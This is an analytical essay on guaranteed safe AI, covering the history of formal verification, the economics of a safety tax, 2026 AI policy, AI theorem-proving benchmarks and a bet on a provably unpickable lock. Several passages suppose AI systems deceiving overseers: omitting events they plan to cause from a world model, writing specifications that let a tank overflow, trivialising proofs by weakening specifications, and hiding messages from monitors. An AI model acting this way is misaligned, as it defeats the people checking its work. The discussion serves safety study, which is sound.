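But researchers have since verified programs that De Millo and colleagues thought no one ever could. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. That ratio is within a factor of three of the one Dijkstra had ridiculed. But a computer checks the proof, so its length matters less than he or his opponents assumed.

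The proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, while designing and writing the program took about two. While working on the proof, the team found 144 defects in the C code, whereas earlier testing and use had found 16. This is the kind of evidence De Millo and colleagues had asked for, although the earlier testing had not been especially thorough. They were partly right about changes, since a new feature that affected many parts of the program took a lot of work to verify, though small, local changes took little.

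In 2011, researchers reported an unusually good test of CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others had verified in about three person-years. They fed randomly generated programs to CompCert and a range of other compilers, and found hundreds of bugs in the others. In CompCert they found a few errors in parts that the proof did not cover, and one in the description of the target chip, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. After Leroy's team fixed these, the researchers found no case in which CompCert translated a program wrongly, despite using about six years of computing time.

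In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

So the proofs worked where they applied, and the faults were mostly at the edges of what they covered. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that large proofs would be worthless unless people read them, but they were right about specifications and, for a long time, about cost. Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee how the physical machine will behave, but in these systems incorrect assumptions about neighbouring software caused far more problems than hardware faults did.

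### What carries over to AI

Omohundro says the 1979 paper set computing back by decades, but there is little evidence for an effect that large. In 1989, Barwise described verification as a big business with millions of dollars in annual funding. McCarthy blamed slow progress on poor ways of writing specifications and inadequate proof software. Hoare's account suggests that most developers stayed away because they had cheaper methods that worked. The paper may still have discouraged students and funders, but the extent would be hard to measure.

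Critics of guaranteed safe AI say the old limits apply again, and they are right about specifications and world models. Dickson's argument about DNA machines and Mars landers is essentially Smith's argument about the moon. The gap between model and world is also wider now, because a model for a general AI might have to predict how someone would respond to persuasion, whereas Barwise worried about predicting how someone would use a mouse and a screen.

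The argument about readers is much weaker now, because with a gatekeeper only a program has to read the proof. People still have to read the specification, and a long, dull one could go unread, like the proofs De Millo and colleagues had in mind. Ammann admits in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she needs and take a great deal of labour to build, but she is counting on AI to change that.

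Hoare's cheaper methods are less reassuring when software has adversaries. Suppose a bug affects one input in 10 billion. A service that handles a million random inputs a day will hit it about once every 27 years, so its owners may reasonably ignore it, but an attacker who finds the bug can use it every day. Verified software has resisted professional hackers in HACMS, a US military research programme, but attackers can also target the places where verified code meets unverified code, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study.

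Both sides of the dispute had in mind programs written by people. Maurer argued that verification could scale because a program with a main part and *n* subroutines needs only *n* + 1 proofs, each of which can rely on the others. His argument depends on programmers dividing their work into parts with separate purposes. Nobody knows how to specify such parts in a neural network, and retraining can change all its weights at once. De Millo and colleagues claimed that a proof about one version of a program gives no information about the next. This was too pessimistic for seL4, but it may well be true of a neural network. A gatekeeper avoids the problem because it needs no proof about the network.

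## Costs, competition and the need for agreement

Even if the specification, the world model and the verifier worked as advocates hope, companies would still have to choose a system with a proof over one without. A *safety tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up by using a safer method. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a high safety tax gives developers an incentive to disregard the method.

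A developer that cares only about money will adopt the verified system if

*T* < *F* + *L* + *C*

where *T* is the safety tax. The other three terms are what the developer can expect to lose by going without verification: *F* in fines, *L* in compensation after accidents, and *C* in custom from buyers who insist on proof.

Here is an example with invented figures. A company's unverified AI system would earn £100 million a year. A verified version would earn £80 million, because it is slower and turns down jobs it can't prove safe, and the specifications and proofs would cost another £10 million. *T* is therefore £30 million. Without verification, the company has a 10% chance of a £50 million fine (*F* is £5 million) and a 2% chance of an accident that costs it £500 million (*L* is £10 million). It also loses £5 million in orders (*C*). These add up to £20 million, which is less than *T*,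 so the company chooses the unverified system.

This calculation leaves out harm that the company would not have to pay for. Suppose the accident would do £5 billion of damage, and the company would go bankrupt after paying £500 million. The expected damage is £100 million a year, more than three times the safety tax, so verification would benefit the public by more than it costs, but the company would still lose money on it. The gap between the damage and what the company would pay is greatest for the disasters that worry advocates most, such as human extinction, which would leave no one to claim compensation.

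The company should also count only the accidents that verification would prevent. If half of all the accidents came from errors in the specification or the world model, which verification would not prevent, *L* would be £5 million instead of £10 million.

### When a rival can go without

Suppose the company has one rival of the same size, and the £20 million it loses by selling a slower product goes to that rival. If both companies verify, customers have nowhere faster to go. Each company then pays only the £10 million for specifications and proofs, and avoids £20 million in expected losses. The table gives the company's yearly gain or loss in millions of pounds, compared with the case where neither verifies:

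| | Rival verifies | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company verifies | +10 | −10 |
| Company does not | +20 | 0 |

The company makes £10 million more by not verifying, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so neither verifies, although both would gain from a rule requiring them to. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, because a third company abroad could otherwise take business from them.

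Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that this pressure is real. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was about safeguards in general, but a company that won't pause alone is unlikely to accept a large safety tax that its competitors avoid.

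### How large is the tax?

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, and would happily use that software wherever it beats machine learning. But he expects learned systems to remain better at some tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with their risks. For example, programmers spent decades writing dictionaries and grammar rules for computer translation before systems that learned from examples overtook them, and nobody has since written rules that translate as well.

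The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, which he called "the bitter lesson." Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the lesson counts against hand-written rules of thumb, not against formal models in general, because AI can use learning and search to help build the models and proofs. That answer is reasonable for a power grid, but it doesn't help with translation, where nobody can state what the proof should establish.

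A gatekeeper lets developers keep the learned system, but they have to pay for proofs of what it does. One commenter thought Omohundro's rule of "no proof, no dangerous action" would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification.

How long a proof takes depends heavily on the task. In the robot simulation described earlier, each check took about two milliseconds, because engineers had already modelled how the robots move. An office assistant that took 1,000 small actions a day, and needed a minute to prove each one safe, would spend nearly 17 hours a day on proofs. Faster proofs would reduce that time but would not help with actions that nobody can specify.

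A company could lose more money from the jobs a verified system rejects than from the delay. In the invented example, the company would break even if the verified version earned £90 million, or 90% of what the unverified one earns. A system that schedules power grid repairs might earn that much, but a general assistant restricted to tasks with checkable answers would probably earn far less.

### From tool to agent

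Some people want to avoid the risks of AI agents by building only tools, which answer questions or write programs and leave people to act. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable. A user can ask the tool for the best action as a list of commands for a robot. A short program can then send the commands to the robot, report the result to the tool and ask for the next action. This "trivial for-loop" turns the tool into an agent, and users have a good reason to write it because nobody then has to approve each step.

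The loop cannot get around a gatekeeper that controls the robot, because every command still needs a proof. If the gatekeeper checks only what leaves the developer's servers, someone has to prove the commands safe for a robot the developer has never seen. A rule that applied only to developers would also not cover the users who write the loops.

Advocates seem to expect AI to do more than answer people's questions one at a time. ARIA is designing its verification toolkit for fleets of AI agents that a small human team would steer and audit. The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more hopeful about tools, and argues in Keep The Future Human that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry if governments prevented AGI and superintelligence. He thinks mathematical proof may be one of the few things strong enough to reinforce such limits. In his plan, governments would still have to decide on the limits,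 and proofs would help enforce them.

### Spreading the cost

Advocates' main reply on cost is that developers can reuse much of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer presumably has to repeat rigorous tests for every new AI, but can check new systems against an existing specification fairly cheaply. Suppose tests cost £6 million per system, while verification costs £50 million once for a specification and a world model, plus £1 million to check each system. Both methods cost £60 million for ten systems, and verification is cheaper for any larger number.

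Reuse is most plausible with a gatekeeper, because the map of a power grid doesn't change when its operator buys a newer AI. But reuse doesn't recover the revenue a company loses because its product is slower or refuses jobs. In the invented example, cutting the cost of specifications and proofs from £10 million to £1 million would reduce the safety tax to £21 million, which is still slightly too much. Many people expect AI to make proofs cheaper, but cheaper proofs wouldn't recover the lost revenue either unless they also let the system accept more jobs.

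In some markets a verified system may earn more than an unverified one. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to meet rigorous safety standards, so an AI system without strong evidence of safety may be impossible to sell to them. ARIA argues that organisations miss out on useful AI because they can't trust it. It estimates potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as balancing the energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. If that is right, companies would adopt verification in these areas without a new law.

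This is the best commercial argument for Ammann's hope that many narrow applications will add up. The argument is much weaker for companies that sell general assistants, since few of their customers ask for a certificate.

### Proofs between rivals

Even when two rivals would both gain from a rule, each needs to know that the other is following it. Dalrymple and colleagues think proof certificates could help, because each side could check the other's. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because they could verify that others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

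Ammann gives the example of an agreement to limit how much computation a cluster uses to train an AI. She thinks assurances based on tests are much harder to trust unless the parties share commercial and strategic secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid the need to share secrets, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Ben because he is colour-blind. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. Ben becomes convinced that the colours differ, but never learns which ball is red.

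Cryptographers have similar methods for proving statements about computer programs. In principle, a company could use them to prove that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing its data or design. But producing such a proof currently takes far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle for a calculation as large as a training run.

The nuclear comparison also shows a limit of certificates. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Similarly, a proof about one computing cluster can't rule out that its owner has another, so rivals would still need inspections, records of chip sales and other ordinary intelligence.

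### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's doubt about whether a proof describes the machine in front of us matters even more between rivals. A typical version of Ammann's cryptographic answer would work like this:

1. The certificate includes a hash (fingerprint) of the program it covers.
2. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside the chip, where the owner isn't supposed to be able to read it.
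3. An outside checker sends the chip a random number. The chip calculates the hash of the program it is running, and uses the key to sign the hash and the number together.
4. The checker confirms the signature and compares the chip's hash with the one in the certificate.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. Ammann suggests that this could become possible with flexHEG, a proposal to build secure components into AI hardware so that the hardware can enforce agreed rules.

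But the person who wants to cheat may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted keys of this kind from fully updated Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an owner can sign the approved program's hash while running a different program. Better tamper protection would make this harder, but a government with its own chip laboratory would be a much more capable opponent than those researchers.

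ARIA wants to fund ways for someone such as a regulator to be confident that a company's proof applies to the right system. It says existing methods need more work before they can do this.

### What a general requirement would involve

Tegmark proposes changing the inequality directly, through the law. He thinks AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds "should be illegal". He compares this to the law on medicines, which bars companies from selling a drug without figures for how often it has bad side effects.

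The comparison supports a demand for numbers better than it supports a demand for proofs. Drug companies get their numbers from trials, not from a formal model of the human body. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the company can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

Legislators would have to decide who must comply. They could set a threshold for the computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a threshold is fairly easy to apply, but training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an AI that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only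 10²⁵ in four years, and its developer would be exempt.

They would also have to decide what counts as compliance. A law that required only a quantitative bound would accept a proof that the chance of catastrophe was below 99%, so the law would need to set a maximum risk. An independent party would have to approve the world model, because otherwise a company could choose one in which harm never happens. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set the acceptable risk through collective deliberation, but different countries might well choose different limits.

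Openly released models are the hardest case, since users can discard the proof. A proof requirement would have to apply before release, or to the chips and data centres that run the model. Customers will also accept less inconvenience from a verified model when a free, unverified one is available. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough if people don't implement them globally.

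### What companies and governments agreed to in 2026

When ARIA launched its programme in 2024, it hoped to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. It first changed direction in November 2025, citing the pace of AI progress, but said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged". In May 2026 it added a political reason, saying that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". It has therefore put more emphasis on making society resilient.

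Later events support that judgement, although demands for some kind of limit on AI have grown. As their sponsors and legal commentators describe them, none of the main commitments, laws and bills of 2026 requires a formal proof.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The evaluators could examine a proof if a company had one, but they usually rely on testing.

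Later that month, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page White House accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so it adds nothing to *F*. It also sets no standard for what auditors must test, so a company could satisfy it equally well with proofs or ordinary tests.

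CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

Existing laws mainly penalize developers for failing to assess, document or disclose risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A developer can comply with all of these laws without a formal proof, so the fines give developers little financial reason to produce one.

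Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the US Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what form their efforts on AI will take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

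In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further, proposing to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that courts could dissolve companies that broke the law and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Penalties that severe would outweigh almost any safety tax. The regulator could in theory make proof a condition of approval, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention it, and even before the election, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass.

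Less sweeping ideas might do more for verification. Crowell & Moring, for example, describe bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. That would raise *L*, and companies could choose the cheapest way to reduce their risk, which for some software might be formal verification.

The other is Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues list remote kill switches among the measures that may be feasible even if their more ambitious proposals fail. An engineer could specify the switch without defining harm, and might be able to prove that it cuts the power whenever an authorised signal arrives. But a company could comply with a switch that its engineers had only tested. The proof also would not cover a copy of the AI running on somebody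 else's computer.

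## Will AI make modelling and proof cheap enough in time?

Nobody could afford to verify much of the world's infrastructure at the price of seL4, whose proof took about ten times as much work as the program itself. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect AI to bring the price down. The work has four parts, each with its own cost:

1. writing the safety specification
2. building the world model
3. finding the proof
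4. having people review whatever the guarantee takes on trust, which is mostly the specification and the world model

Suppose a guarantee for a water company's control system takes 100 months of skilled work: 15 for the specification, 25 for the world model, 50 for the proof and 10 for the review. If AI eliminates the proof work, the total falls to 50 months, and better theorem provers can't lower it any further. To bring the total down to 10 months, the work on the other three parts would also have to fall by four-fifths.

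All four kinds of work must also become practical before the AI systems that people want to contain become too dangerous to help with them. An AI that helps to write a world model could leave out an event it plans to cause. This deadline matters least for the proof, because a checker will reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it. People could still use a dangerous AI as a prover, with precautions against hidden messages, but they could not safely let it write the specification or the world model without another way to check them.

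### Programs that come with proofs

Almost all the measured progress concerns the third cost. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and eleven colleagues, including Tegmark, tested language models on *vericoding*, in which an AI receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Their collection contains 12,504 specifications for three verification tools: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which checks Rust programs. They took many of the tasks from programming exercises and software manuals.

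One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the two numbers, but leaves the method to the AI. If the tool rejects the answer, the AI gets the error messages and can try again, usually up to five attempts in total.

In a 2025 talk, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Anyone can get the higher rates by running all nine models on each task and using the checker to pick out a correct answer, but this costs more than running one model.

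Dafny's built-in solver finds many proof steps by itself, whereas in Lean the AI has to supply more of them. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned to use Lean mainly for mathematics. Proofs in Verus have to account for limits on the size of whole numbers, the complication that spoiled the first proof about removing a minus sign.

Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, compared with about 8,700 in seL4. Longer answers failed more often. Tasks like the binary addition were among the hardest. Even with ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 48% of these harder tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

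Tegmark also reported a rise from 68% to 96% in a year on an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to add the hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof. The 96% again combines several models, but the 68% belongs to a single model from 2024. A fairer comparison is with the best single model in 2025, which scored 89%. That is still fast progress, since failures fell by about two-thirds. However, some of the 782 programs came from public code on GitHub, so newer models may have been trained on them.

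### From exercises to whole projects

Specialised systems may do much better. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites the AI company Harmonic's claim that its system scored 96.8% on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. In Bursuc and colleagues' test, the nine general-purpose models together solved 25% of the same set. Harmonic reported its own score, and the conditions may have been very different. The company used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on mathematics olympiad problems.

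In 2026, researchers moved on to larger programs. *Vero* (2026) is a set of 43 multi-module Lean projects adapted from real software. An AI agent receives specifications and has to write both the code and the proofs that the code meets them. The paper attributes the agents' remaining failures to "repository-scale organization" (arranging a large program so that all its proofs fit together) rather than to a lack of skill at individual proofs.

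*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build verified versions of published algorithms. Even after each part had been proved separately, the complete program still had to pass Dafny's checks. The paper's ten-step procedure for such work is useful to programmers but doesn't show how often an agent would succeed without their help.

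*Vero* leaves out most programs whose parts run at the same time, although software for power grids and networks often works that way. It also doesn't test changes to already verified programs, which were one of De Millo and colleagues' main worries in 1979. *SWE-Proof* (2026) comes closer to ordinary maintenance by testing whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs.

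### 722 manuscripts

The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every failure took as much computing as a success, and each family answered one problem, the model would have used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per solved problem, whereas a mathematician might spend months on one.

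About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository. The percentage counts results rather than manuscripts, and one family may contain several manuscripts about the same result. If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 families have a Lean proof for it.

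The manuscripts without Lean proofs show why such proofs matter. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that no one has checked in Lean.

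Formalisation itself has become quick. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results that the company's model had also formalised in Lean. A month later, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.

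But mathematicians don't need a world model, and they often start from a problem that others have already stated precisely. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about the effort needed to find proofs, but very little about the effort needed to model a water system.

### A valid proof of something else

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and found that they don't match. For example, a lemma in the written proof states a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, but object that this doesn't verify the written argument. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

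Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof of this, which wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the chatbot's version might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

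A mismatch between the AI's explanation and its proof is mostly harmless for a gatekeeper, because any valid proof of the required statement will do. The problem is much more serious if the statement itself doesn't match the intended requirement, since the gatekeeper would then enforce the wrong rule.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works in every case. Their examples are more informative about how often an AI will misread an ordinary sentence about a water tank, which the proof doesn't establish.

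### Can AI write the specification?

Most tests of verified programming give the model the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) says that the vericoding benchmark requires code and a proof, while VERINA also requires the specification. VERINA's 2025 evaluation scored specification, code and proof separately, with one attempt at each. The best model wrote a correct and complete specification about half the time, but found a proof less than 5% of the time. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) was harder because the model had to write all three from a description in English.

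The scores below are for the best single model in each test:

| Test | The AI receives | The AI writes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny verification, 2025 | Specification and program | Hints for the proof | 89% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Specification | Program and proof | 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus, 18% in Lean |
| VERINA, 2025 | Description in English | Specification | About half |
| VERINA, 2025 | Specification and program | Proof | Under 5% |
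| *VerifyThisBench*, 2025 | Description in English | Specification, program and proof | Under 4% |

These scores are old for the field, and newer models would surely do better. In VERINA, specifications were easier than proofs, but the tasks are short exercises with clear intended results, so the researchers could test each specification against known answers. For a DNA synthesiser or a power grid, people would first have to agree on what they wanted.

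### Can AI build the world model?

Dickson and Ammann disagree most about modelling. Dickson expects AI's help with it to come too late to stop the first serious threats, while Ammann expects AI assistants to help people build models well before then. No benchmark results comparable to vericoding scores support either forecast.

There is good evidence that AI can learn to predict some physical systems. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather data, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. But nobody can audit GraphCast as they would a set of equations, and its forecasts have no certified error limit. It would be at grade 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, whereas the guarantees Ammann wants need models that people can inspect.

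AI may have improved faster at proof than at modelling partly because proofs are easy to check. A program can check a million attempts without human help, and developers can train an AI on the results. Checking a model of a pump requires comparing it with a real pump, and a year of normal operation may reveal nothing about how the pump behaves in a flood. AI assistants will probably help most with modelling things for which there are plenty of records, such as the weather or electricity demand, and least with rare disasters.

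People have also written far less engineering than mathematics in formal languages. In 2024, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* noted that formal libraries lacked many of the practices of mechanical engineers. It proposed building a library that covered everything mechanical engineers use, along with precise specifications for other branches of engineering. An AI modelling a pumping station would have to write many of its own definitions, and people would have to review them, whereas an AI proving a theorem in Lean can draw on thousands that mathematicians have already checked.

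Researchers could test Ammann's forecast by asking engineers to model the same pumping station, some with an AI assistant and some without. They could compare how long each model took to build, then count how often the station did something the model ruled out. They would also have to check how much behaviour each model allowed, because a model that allowed everything would never be wrong.

### The forecasts of August 2024

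*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, also made several forecasts, including that theorem proving at the level of a human PhD was "likely about two years away", a view it attributed to many researchers in the field. That forecast has held up well. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, said that during 2026 AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. This is one person's impression, but OpenAI's formalised results support it.

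Goldhaber and Omohundro also thought that within two years an AI tool might turn a statement of requirements into a formally verified implementation in an afternoon. Their example was industrial control software that might have taken a team a year to design, build and test. This had largely come true by 2026 for short programs with a formal specification, but *Vero*'s conclusion suggests that larger projects were still difficult that August.

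Their most ambitious claims were part of what they called "a potential positive scenario", rather than a firm prediction. In 2025, developers would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to write verified software. Organisations would feed it their existing code and documents and receive secure replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Nothing like this happened in 2025. That September, Bursuc and colleagues still described formal verification as "niche" and said people applied it to only a tiny fraction of software.

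The scenario depended on better proofs and on the AI working out each specification from old code and documents, which are often incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. If a payroll program rounds every payment down, the AI can't tell from the code whether this is a mistake or company policy. Someone has to decide which it is before the AI can prove that the replacement is correct.

Based on their forecasts, Goldhaber and Omohundro advised people to spend less effort on building systems with current tools and more on preparing specifications, models and libraries that stronger AI could use later. Progress in theorem proving since then supports that advice.

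Tegmark's longer-term hope is less certain. He conjectures that as a neural network becomes more intelligent, it can turn a larger share of its knowledge into verified code. If he is right, the method would work best with the systems that are most dangerous to rely on.

### Who checks a specification that an AI wrote?

Suppose the water company asks an AI to formalise the rule that its tank must never overflow. The AI writes that the gauge must never read more than 100. This looks reasonable, and another AI proves that the controller obeys it. Then the gauge sticks at 90, and the tank overflows even though the controller still obeys the rule. The proof-checker could not have caught the mistake, and the formula would look the same whether the AI had made an honest error or intended the tank to overflow.

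Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem. An AI can make a proof trivial by replacing the specification with one that is always true, or by inserting a command that makes the tool assume the result. They checked for such tricks and didn't let the models change the specifications. That restriction isn't possible when the AI has to write the specification.

Their results also give some idea of how often honest errors get through. They had used language models to translate many specifications from one verification language to another, and another AI check to compare the translations with the originals. When they inspected a random sample of the tasks that the models had solved, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Roughly a quarter of the valid proofs in the sample were therefore about something other than what people had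 intended, even though these were small programming tasks. Some of the weak specifications were already weak in the human-written originals. The sample may also overstate the problem, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so more likely to be among the solved tasks.

People can read the specification themselves. If a specification for a city's power grid ran to 3,000 pages and a reviewer could read five pages an hour, three reviewers who each read all of it would need 1,800 hours in total, about one person's working year. Many governments could afford that. But the reviewers could read every page and still not notice that a hospital was missing from the specification, and they would have to review it again whenever the grid changed.

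The response to OpenAI's manuscripts shows that AI can produce proofs faster than people can review them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found one with a Lean proof. Another mathematician told The Verge that even reading the summaries was overwhelming. OpenAI has also claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof is correct before releasing it. A Lean proof can greatly reduce this work, because reviewers need to check only the theorem's statement and definitions. For a proof about a power grid, however, most of the work would be in the definitions.

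A second AI could write its own specification from the same instructions, and a computer could look for cases where the two specifications differ. Suppose each AI misreads 5% of the clauses. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread only 0.25% of the clauses, and the comparison could expose most of the other errors. But models trained on similar text will often misread an instruction such as "remove duplicates" in the same way, and the comparison won't reveal that mistake.

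Dividing the work by how much people trust each AI may be safer. A weaker model that people have studied for years could help with the specification and the world model, while a stronger, untrusted one finds the proofs. The weaker model might still make mistakes, but it would be less able to deceive people subtly. This works only if a model can become good enough at modelling before it becomes too dangerous to trust, and tests so far don't show whether that is possible.

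ARIA's plans depend heavily on AI assistants, and the agency treats their reliability as an open question. That reliability will largely determine how much people have to review. If an assistant gets one clause in 100 wrong, a specification with 2,000 clauses will contain about 20 errors, and reviewers won't know where they are. If reviewers find 90% of the errors, about two will remain.

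## Tests, bets and results so far

Few people on either side have named a result that would change their minds. The clearest exception is a bet about a mechanical lock.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 essay listed projects people could start on, including designing locks that provably can't be mechanically picked. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that either nobody would attempt this, or the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or somebody would pick the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, saying that he isn't into betting and had only said that people should do these projects, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

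### Ten to one against a lock

For Goldhaber to win, somebody must produce a formally verified lock design by the end of 2026, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and attackers must be able to study it in advance. Somebody must also make at least three consistent copies. Experts must then make credible attempts to pick the lock and fail by the end of 2027, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker convention Defcon.

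Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock somebody can make only once isn't much use, and that attackers might bend a part a few hours into the challenge. The arbiter they chose was on the team that runs LessWrong, the online forum where they made the bet. He knew little about the field and expected to defer to a majority vote of his colleagues.

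| Outcome | Hatfield-Dodds | Goldhaber |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying lock by the end of 2026 | Wins $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Somebody picks the lock by the end of 2027 | Wins $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Experts try to pick it and fail | Loses $10,000 | Wins $10,000 |
| No credible attempt to pick it, or doubt about whether anyone produced it | Gives $5,000 to charity | Gives $500 to charity |

Leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives the lock more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%). Goldhaber could therefore have taken it while thinking the lock was unlikely.

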